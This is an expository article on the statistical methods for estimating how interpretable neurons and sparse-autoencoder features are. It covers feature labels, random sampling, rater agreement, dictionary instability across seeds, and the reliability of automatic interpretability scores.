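The best-known dispute about sampling concerns the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic introduced to the public as "a feature sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of this feature and three other showcase features matched the text that activated them. Opus scored roughly 1,000 activations of each feature, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the description cleanly identifies. Strong activations of the bridge feature scored high, and the scores fell as the activation weakened.

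The paper suggests several reasons for the decline. The activation may reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or how closely the text relates to it. The SAE may have separated its features imperfectly, or other features may interfere. The label may be slightly wrong. If the feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks because they are related to the bridge, those firings are meaningful and the label is too narrow, but if the weak firings come from interference, they are noise and the label may be right.

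The 2024 blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge gives a false sense of security. From a graph in the Anthropic paper, the post estimates that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's firings and that the text behind a median firing is irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases. The post also objects to showing examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength without giving the share of firings in each, and proposes captions such as "0.4% of activations".

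The 10% figure is approximate because it was read from a graph by eye. If Anthropic's roughly 1,000 scored firings were a random sample, a count from the same data would estimate the true figure to within about two percentage points.

One reader replied that a count of firings gives too much weight to weak ones, which affect the model's predictions less. The reader suggested dividing the feature's total activation on text about the bridge by its total activation on all text. If the label fits 10% of firings, and those firings are on average ten times as strong as the rest, the label covers 53% of the total activation. For it to cover 90%, those firings would have to be 81 times as strong as the rest. In the example with 10,000 firings, the same weighting gives about 63%, if the stronger firings are spread evenly and each firing lies at the middle of its interval.

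Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. The case for this is strong in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. When they switched off the Arabic feature, predictions changed more where it had been more active. They concede that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. Templeton and colleagues add that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, which suggests that weak activations matter little.

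In the same paper, Templeton and colleagues compared how active features were on two prompts with how much the output changed when they switched each one off. The correlation was only 0.12. Attribution, an estimate of each feature's effect that takes less compute, had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured change. These correlations compare different features, so they don't contradict the claim that any one feature has more effect when it is more active. But they do mean activation is a poor stand-in for importance, and a label's share of total activation should not be read as its share of the feature's influence.

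The reader who proposed the weighting also accepted part of the criticism. Suppose a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands the bridge feature only at high activation will understand the combination only when the bridge feature is strongly active.

Which figure matters depends on how the feature will be used. If a company shut down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature fired, there would be many false alarms, according to the blog post, because that feature, like the bridge feature, fires on a lot of unrelated text. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. Weighting by activation doesn't help here, because each false alarm is a nuisance however weakly the feature fires. But the weak firings hardly matter to someone who sets the bridge feature to ten times its maximum to change how Claude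 talks. On the published evidence, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good name for what high activation of this feature means but a poor description of its typical firing. A caption that gave the activation level at which the label holds would serve both uses.

Neither side has much evidence on how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues say sensitivity is hard to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. These sentences are easy cases because each one defines the bridge. The blog post proposes a broader but still simple test, which is to search a large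 body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation at each occurrence.

### Writing inputs to test a label

Researchers can also write their own inputs, including some that should not activate the unit. Templeton and colleagues did this for the code error feature. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, but a detector of Python or of typos could have done the same. So they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, where the feature fired, and in ordinary English, where it did not. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no typo. Each new input ruled out a label that fit the earlier ones. A larger collection of top examples might never have ruled these labels out, because misspelled variables and misspelled English rarely appear in otherwise similar texts.

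Ronge and colleagues applied the same approach to labels written by a language model. Their January 2026 paper used publicly available SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1, with about 32,000 features per layer. They first reported a success with a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which responded to a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese. They wrote sentences for each level of Anthropic's 0-to-3 scale, and the feature's activation rose with each level. When they amplified the feature, the model's stated favorite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Even this feature missed some words that its label should cover, including "ristretto" and "crema".

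Other labels did worse. Besides the feature that fires on "coffin" as well as "coffee", Ronge and colleagues found these:

- A feature for the word "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on exposure in photography.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison. It does not fire on the word "coffee" alone.

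Several of these labels probably fit the texts the language model was given. In most writing, "exposure" may well refer to hazards more often than to photographs, so a small sample of strong firings could easily include no uses from photography.

Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. One layer had five features about coffee, whose labels emphasized different aspects, such as cafés or cultural significance. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit that label better than the other four. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded most to its own terms, but the matching feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee" but responded differently to the same text.

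These tests show that an automatic label can be wrong in ways that only a deliberately chosen input reveals, but they don't measure how often that happens. Ronge and colleagues also note that it can be hard to tell whether the feature or its label is at fault. When the "exposure" feature fires on photography, the feature may mix several concepts, or it may consistently track the word "exposure" and have a bad description. In the second case, the feature is interpretable and a better label would fix the problem.

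### Images made by optimization

For image networks, researchers can also show feature visualizations, which are generated images. These avoid the quirks of any one dataset, but they are even further from typical inputs than the photographs that activate the unit most.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes visualizations the way it processes photographs. They visualized the units in the last layer of Inception v1, each of which stands for one class of object, such as cats. Training determined what these units detect, so that isn't in dispute. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

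The team measured this layer by layer, using the correlation between the activations that two images produce. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where photographs of cats had about as much in common with the "cat" visualization as with photographs of airplanes or pizza. Similarity rose in the last third.

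Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can convey "cat" without the colors and textures of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they found low similarity even in middle layers, whose units supposedly respond to parts of objects and where a useful picture of a cat should resemble a cat. They conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That conclusion is fair for the units they tested, but those were all in the last layer of one network. Units in earlier layers have shorter paths from the image, so less can diverge along the way. The experiment also doesn't undermine the case for curve detectors in the same network, since visualizations were only one of seven lines of evidence for them.

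Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn about a unit from the images that activate it most and least. Suppose a person knows those two images and their activations, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never off by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images that behaves quite differently in between. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee that the person can tell whether the new image's activation will be in the upper or lower half of the range.

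This result concerns the worst case. Trained units may be far more regular than the ones in the proof, and people who use visualizations rely on the assumption that they are. Evidence for that assumption has to come from inputs other than the one that activates the unit most. The proof does not depend on how the maximum is found, so it also applies when that input is a photograph or a passage of text.

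People with access to a network can also manipulate its visualizations to mislead. Even without such manipulation, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest what a unit might detect, but not to confirm it, and always showing them with dataset examples.

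## Drawing a sample of units and estimating how many are interpretable

Well-chosen inputs can show what one unit does, but not how many other units are as easy to interpret. To estimate that, researchers have to pick units by a rule that ignores how interpretable they look, judge whether each one is interpretable, and calculate how much the result could be off by chance.

### From a list of units to an interval

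The procedure has five steps:

1. List the population, for example every feature in one SAE trained on one layer.
2. Say which units to leave out, and how many there are.
3. Draw units at random from the rest.
4. Have people rate the units without knowing which type of unit they are looking at.
5. Report the share they judged interpretable, with an interval around it.

Excluding features from the sample can greatly change the estimated share that are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues excluded 11% of their 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. If 70% of the other 3,636 were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share for the whole set would be 62%. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model, more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features responded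 to the same thing, and he could not work out what it was. Bricken and colleagues think their ultra-rare features are an artifact of SAE training. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a study of the network, but a reader who wants to know how much of an SAE is usable still needs to know how many features were excluded.

In a simple random sample, every remaining unit has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, researchers sort the units into groups and draw a set number from each, so they can't miss a small group by chance. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses stratification to compare types of SAE fairly. It tests SAEs that store far fewer learned parameters than a standard one, drawing 25 features from each type with the same mix of frequent and rare features. If the mixes differed, one type could seem more interpretable just because its sample had more features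 that are easy to interpret.

Raters should not know which method they are rating, because they may be more generous to the one they expect to do better. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated generated images for 100 random features without knowing which of three methods had made them. All three methods illustrated the same 100 features, so a sample with unusually many easy features would have helped all of them.

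Suppose raters judge 70 of 100 random features to be clear. The true share p could be somewhat higher or lower. The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p for which a result of 70 would be unsurprising:

|0.70 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100)

This holds for p from about 60% to 78%. With 14 clear features out of 20, the interval would be 48% to 85%, and with 700 out of 1,000 it would be 67% to 73%. Population size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 100 random features give about as precise an estimate for an SAE with 34 million features as for one with 4,096.

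Intervals also help prevent reading too much into small differences. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models serving as judges found a concept for all 25 features from the standard SAE but only 21 of 25 from the most compressed one. The intervals, 87% to 100% and 65% to 94%, overlap. If the two SAEs were equally good and four of the 50 features had no clear concept, all four would come from the compressed SAE about 5% of the time. The judges also rated the compressed SAE's features about 0.8 points less coherent on a five-point scale, which makes a real difference more likely than the counts alone would.

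The interval accounts only for chance in which units were sampled, not for mistakes by the raters. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the randomly drawn sets of sentences. If raters accept every clear unit and 14% of meaningless ones, a sample of 100 units with 70 accepted contains only about 65 clear ones.

### A share of features or a share of firings

In a hypothetical SAE with 1,000 features, 900 are clean and fire 10 times each per million tokens, and the other 100 are unclear and fire 1,000 times each. Over a million tokens, the clean features fire 9,000 times in total and the unclear ones 100,000 times. So 90% of the features are clean, but they account for only about 8% of the firings (9,000 ÷ 109,000).

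The 90% figure is right for someone who picks a feature at random from a catalogue. But most of the features active on a passage of text will be unclear, so 8% is the better guide for someone who starts from the text and looks up its active features. A paper that reports only the 90% figure can mislead readers about how well the SAE explains ordinary text.

A small random sample may miss the problem, since 20 features drawn at random from these 1,000 have about a 12% chance of including no unclear ones. Researchers could avoid this with a stratified sample, drawing 50 features from the 100 that fire often and 50 from the 900 that fire rarely. Half of that sample would be clean, but this 50% reflects only the sample's design. To get an estimate for the SAE, researchers weight each group's result by its number of features or its number of firings. The same ratings give 90% when weighted by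 features and 8% when weighted by firings.

A feature can fire often and barely affect the output, so researchers can also weight units by their importance to the network's decisions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* does this for six image networks. The researchers drew one random image from each of 559 broad classes and took the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for each image. This gave 1,677 selections per network but only 500 to 1,300 different features, because some features were selected for several images. Counting a feature each time it is selected suits a study of what drives the networks' decisions. The result does not describe the typical feature in the SAE, which may never be among the top three for any image.

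The same study left out features that fire on more than 10% of image patches, the small squares into which these networks divide an image. This removed only about 7 to 90 of several thousand features per network, but so few features can still account for a large share of activity. Each patch activates 38 features, so 90 features that each fire on at least a tenth of patches would make up at least nine of those 38 on average, or about a quarter of all firings.

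### The ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*

The blind ratings that Bricken and colleagues used to look beyond "those cherry-picked features" show what a small random sample can support. For each unit, the rater, co-author Adam Jermyn, first formed an interpretation and then gave points for five things:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
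- how well it fit the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next (0 to 3)
- whether any of those predicted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum is 14, because the fourth item applies only if the third gets less than full marks. Jermyn scored each activation interval separately, 412 in all for the 162 units. The features' median of 12 is close to the maximum, while a score of 0, the neurons' median, means that he could not form a hypothesis.

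The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the sampling. It is good evidence that, in this layer of this small model, a typical feature that fires often enough to study is clearer than a typical neuron. The median of 12 doesn't give the share of features that are interpretable, because it means only that at least half of the scores were 12 or higher. The sample is also effectively smaller than 412, because each unit supplied about two and a half intervals on average, and intervals from the same unit tend to get similar scores. Evenly spaced intervals also give extra weight to the rare strong firings.

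Only one person did the rating, so we don't know how far another would have agreed. The rater was also an author who knew which result the team hoped for, and who may sometimes have recognized a neuron by its jumble of unrelated texts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method is labor-intensive and the sample therefore small.

Later work shows that using a second rater is practical. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two annotators independently pass or fail the interpretations of 40 features on plausibility, without seeing the scores from the automatic system under test. They agreed on 92.5% of the features. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, given the annotators' pass rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.826, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 40 features came from different layers and from low, middle and high automatic scores,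 so the share that passed would need reweighting to estimate the share among all features.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how closely their showcase features and the rest matched counterparts in a second network. All four showcase features had correlations of at least 0.85 with their counterparts. The median was 0.72 for all the features they compared and 0.46 for neurons. So typical features recurred, though less exactly than the showcase ones.

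### Counting every unit

If a layer is small enough, researchers can examine every unit instead of a sample. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports counts of interpretable units for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image network. For the baseline, people looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short phrases for the unit. Raters then checked the phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they judged its phrase valid.

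| Layer | Interpretable units | Share | Votes that the human-written phrase fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% |

Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64%) were interpretable in this sense. This percentage has no sampling error because it covers every unit. A figure showing units from layer 5 would still make layer 2 look more interpretable than it is. The counts are also based only on the patches that activate each unit most strongly.

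Network Dissection labels units automatically. It uses a collection of images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it finds the places where activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the places where each concept appears. The score for a concept is the area the two have in common divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

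That threshold is low. If the unit's highlighted area and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 (77 ÷ 1,923 = 0.04). A unit can therefore qualify as a "dog" detector even if most of what it highlights isn't a dog. An overlap of 77 pixels is still far above chance. If the two areas were unrelated and each covered 0.5% of all pixels, they would share about five. Zhou and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks about the same. The automatic counts are therefore useful for comparing networks, but much less useful for estimating what share of units a person would understand.

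The list of concepts also limits the counts. A unit that detects something outside the list scores badly, however clear it is. If a unit matches several concepts, it gets only the best-fitting label. The method's labels also sometimes differ from people's descriptions, as with one unit labeled "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

Researchers have also examined all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of Inception v1 by hand and sorted them into families, such as detectors for curves, small circles or fur. This catalogue is a good check on cherry-picking because anyone can look up the neurons left out of the figures. The researchers also found mistakes in automatic labels, such as a neuron that matched cats best but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. But the catalogue doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many neurons are interpretable. The researchers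 studied a few neurons at length and many others for only a few minutes, and they describe some families as categories of convenience. They also chose the early layers partly because these are easier to study.

Even a complete list of neurons can miss some of what a layer represents. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from individual neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

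### Testing people on units from nine vision models

Examining every unit by hand soon becomes expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) estimated in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that their test would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), so they tested a sample of 767 units from nine models.

In their test, participants answer a question that has a right answer instead of judging whether a unit looks clear. Each participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

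People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were feature visualizations. The newest models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on hundreds of times as many images.

The 80% is the share of answers that were correct, not the share of units that are interpretable. If people understood 60% of the units perfectly and guessed on the rest, they would score 80% (60 + 40 ÷ 2). They would also score 80% if they understood every unit moderately well. The researchers found large differences between units within the same model, which an average doesn't show.

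Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because many networks have more units in their later layers. If one layer has 64 units and another has 1,024, each unit in the smaller layer is 16 times as likely to be chosen. Their averages therefore describe a typical layer more than a typical unit. This suits comparisons between networks of different shapes, but estimating the share of all units that are interpretable would require weighting the layers by size.

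They also calculated in advance that they needed at least 86 units per model to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, and they settled on 84 to get a whole number of participants. A study of this size could easily miss a difference of three or four points, so its finding that scale doesn't help still allows for a small benefit.

Each unit got 30 responses, which gives a fairly precise score for that unit. But testing more units with fewer responses each gives a better estimate of a model's average. Suppose the units' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 80%. With 84 units and 30 responses each, the standard error of the average is about 1.8 points. Spreading the same 2,520 responses over 840 units would cut it to 0.9. Repeated responses reduce the noise in each unit's score, but not the error that comes from which units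 happened to be drawn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reached the same conclusion from a pilot study and tested more features as a result.

The easy version of the test used the images with the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the two new images from slightly less extreme levels, the 99th percentile and its counterpart at the low end, accuracy fell sharply for the two models they retested. With feature visualizations as examples, it fell almost to chance. The units that were clearest in the easy test were not always clear in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the less extreme images belonged to a separate kind of behavior, which would have made the harder test unfair.

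A more serious problem is that people can score above chance on the test without useful examples of what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a repeat in which the nine strongly activating images were replaced with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out one answer from the images that activate the unit least.

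In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own, so the ranking reverses. But ViT-B/32 also had more room to improve. As a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, the two gains are almost equal, at about 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32. The test therefore can't show which model is easier to interpret, even with a random sample of units.

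### A dictionary is one draw

Once a network is trained, its population of neurons is fixed. The set of features in an SAE, often called its dictionary, also depends on the seed, the random numbers with which the SAE's own training begins. A sample of features therefore involves two random draws, first of the dictionary and then of features from it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this matters by training pairs of SAEs on the same network and data, with only the seed different. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, once by the direction the SAE uses to detect the feature and once by the direction it uses to write the feature back into the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons picked the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7,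 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The share of features that met this test was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored well on an automatic test. Paulo and Belrose say they picked this example for its high score, so it is not evidence that such features are common. On average, features that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher.

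Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, training 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The higher overlap fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries agree more, though the models and layers also differ. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

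The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random features of each kind, using four unstable features for every stable one to allow for this difference. Losing the unstable features still worsened the network's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often for unstable features and phrases more often for stable ones.

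Together, the unstable features from one run cover much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they aren't simply noise. Only the individual directions differ, as when two people lay differently angled grids over the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that instability can arise this way, but they caution that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

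An interval calculated from one SAE applies only to that SAE. Two SAEs with different features may still have similar shares of interpretable features. Researchers can check this by training several SAEs, sampling features from each and reporting how much the share varies. For a single feature shown as an example, it is more useful to report how often it reappears across the SAEs.

The features an SAE finds depend on its size as well as its seed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* informally compares 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed for its SAE with one million features against those listed for its SAE with 34 million. Only seven had a related feature in the second list. "Biological weapons" appeared in both lists, for example, but the second had nothing corresponding to phishing or political revolution. The writer concluded that SAEs do not consistently find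 the same features.

One reader objected that Anthropic's lists were never exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of all 34 million features would find at least some of the missing ones. The writer accepted that this was plausible. The objection is strong because a feature's absence from a published selection is poor evidence that the SAE lacks it. Some of the seven matches were also loose, such as "villainous plots to take over the world" with "expressions of desire to seize power". The tally could therefore be too low or too high. A confidence interval around 7 out of 22 would not help, because nobody drew the 22 features at random.

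Recurrence is also not always easy to define when dictionaries differ in size. In the experiments by Bricken and colleagues, an SAE with 512 features had one for base64 text, while an SAE with 4,096 had three, one of which fired mainly on the digits, so it is unclear whether the original feature recurred. Such splitting also affects estimates of the share of features that are interpretable. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If all of them are interpretable, each counts separately toward that share, and the more finely the SAE divides "the", the more of these features a random sample will tend to include.

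## Scoring many units automatically, and why the best-scoring ones mislead

People can rate a few hundred units, but an SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to describe features and test the descriptions. The resulting autointerpretability scores can cover a whole SAE, but the highest-scoring features are usually less clear than their scores suggest.

### From firings to a score

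Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline:

1. They ran ten million tokens of text through a network and recorded where each SAE feature fired.
2. For each feature, they picked 40 short passages in which it fired and marked the tokens it fired on.
3. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short description of what the marked tokens had in common.
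4. They gave the description and other passages to a language model acting as a judge, which predicted where the feature would fire. The score measures how well the predictions matched the recorded activations.

Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. Scoring them costs more, and researchers do it in several ways.

| Score | What the judge does | How researchers calculate the score | Score from guessing |
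|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages in which the feature fires | Average of two shares: firing passages accepted and other passages rejected | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | The same average, for correctly and incorrectly marked passages | 0.5 |
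| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the description | Average precision, with passages ranked by activation | The share of passages with the concept |

Average precision is high when the passages that contain the concept are also the ones that activate the feature most. Researchers rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. For each passage that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the passages from the top of the ranking down to that one contain it, and then they average these shares. If the concept appears only in the passages ranked first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + ¾) ÷ 3, or about 0.92.

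A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every firing but also fits many places where the feature doesn't fire, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses every firing after "won't". The narrow description is easy to identify with detection. The broad one often still scores well, because the non-firing passages are a random sample of text and few of them contain "stop".

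### What the choice of passages rewards

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation, a way to score descriptions of neurons, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to Bau Lab's summary, *Automated Interpretability*, they ran 50,000 passages through the network, and GPT-4 wrote each description from the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting" in its announcement of the same title.

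Scoring descriptions on a mixture of top and random passages takes little compute, because a few examples are enough to include some strong firings. A description scores well if it separates the strongest firings from unrelated text. An SAE feature typically fires in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so random passages contain almost none of its weak firings, and a description that doesn't cover them scores almost as well.

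With the mixture, a judge can also raise its score by recognizing the right passages without knowing which tokens matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated the score on 400 of the GPT-2 neurons for a predictor that knows only each passage's average activation and assigns that number to every token in the passage. It would average 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No real judge has those averages, but the comparison shows how much of the score can come from differences between passages.

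Even the best scores in the collection were a weak guarantee that a description was accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, treating each description as a prediction of when the neuron would fire. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where the descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the actual firings.

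Paulo and colleagues instead tested descriptions across the whole activation range. They ranked a feature's firings by activation, took ten passages from each tenth, and added 100 passages in which the feature did not fire. This test gives higher scores to descriptions that hold for weak firings as well as strong ones. In a comparison on more than 500 features, descriptions written from top examples were better at ruling out passages where the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the firings, especially weak ones. Descriptions written from randomly chosen firings covered more of the firings. Those written from examples spread evenly across the tenths were sometimes too vague to be useful.

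Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest passages would have hidden this difference. EleutherAI's explanation is that a description does best on the kind of passages it came from. A description can therefore score well merely because the researchers chose the passages for writing it and testing it in the same way.

Some recent work still scores features using only their strongest activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the average score of 100 random features, after filtering out those with weak activations or too few passages. GPT-4o reads each feature's top-activating passages and returns a description and a score together. *ScopeSAE* validated GPT-4o's judgments against human annotators, so the scores probably reflect how coherent those passages look to people, but GPT-4o never has to predict anything about new text.

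### The same features on another draw

If a score measures something about a feature, the feature should get roughly the same score when researchers repeat the test with different passages. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this in July 2026 with all four scores, on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the body of text (the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
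- the draw of examples, with five random sets of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the language model that wrote the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and always used Gemini Flash as the judge. For comparison, they scored three SAE designs.

To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

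ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the test is repeated. If repeating the test never changed any feature's score, the ICC would be 1. If two scores for the same feature were no more alike than scores for two different features, it would be 0, though estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues regard values under 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

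| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores stayed fairly consistent when only the wording changed. They were much less consistent when the passages changed. Using a different collection of text could partly explain this, since a feature for computer code may well look different on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, and a change of collection can't explain disagreement between random draws from the same one.

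The test's small size probably explains much of this. With ten passages of each kind, one changed verdict moves a detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the features' scores within a draw was about 0.055, so one verdict could move a feature past many others in the ranking.

These scores are often used to compare SAE designs, but the design mattered much less than the pipeline. In the paper's text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. A table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. The table's shares add up to about 100% without including variance between features, so they show only the relative sizes of the five sources. They also don't prove that the designs are equally good, because a real difference could be too small for these noisy scores to detect.

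The rankings were just as unstable. The draw experiment on Pythia had 239 features, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.4 features on average. The ten best features in one draw and the ten best in another shared about 0.3 features when ranked by simulation, just under one when ranked by detection, and a little over two when ranked by fuzzing. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best by detection stayed the same.

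Van der Ben and colleagues say that mean scores are stable even though rankings are not. Across the five draws on Pythia, this held for detection (means from 0.61 to 0.63) and fuzzing, but not for simulation (−0.12 to 0.52) or purity (0.30 to 0.62). Chance variation in individual features' scores would nearly average out over 239 features, leaving the mean uncertain by only about 0.03, so something must have changed for all the features at once, perhaps how the scoring passages were put together.

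A shift of this kind lowers the ICC without changing the order of the features, so the values near zero exaggerate how much the order changed. The order did change, though, as the lack of overlap between the top tens shows. The descriptions are not the main cause of the changes in score. One feature got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

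### Why the best scores fall

Suppose the mean detection score in a study is 0.65 and the reliability is 0.18, the value for a new draw on Pythia. The authors choose a feature for their figure because it scored 0.95. The best estimate of its score on a fresh draw is:

0.65 + 0.18 × (0.95 − 0.65) ≈ 0.70

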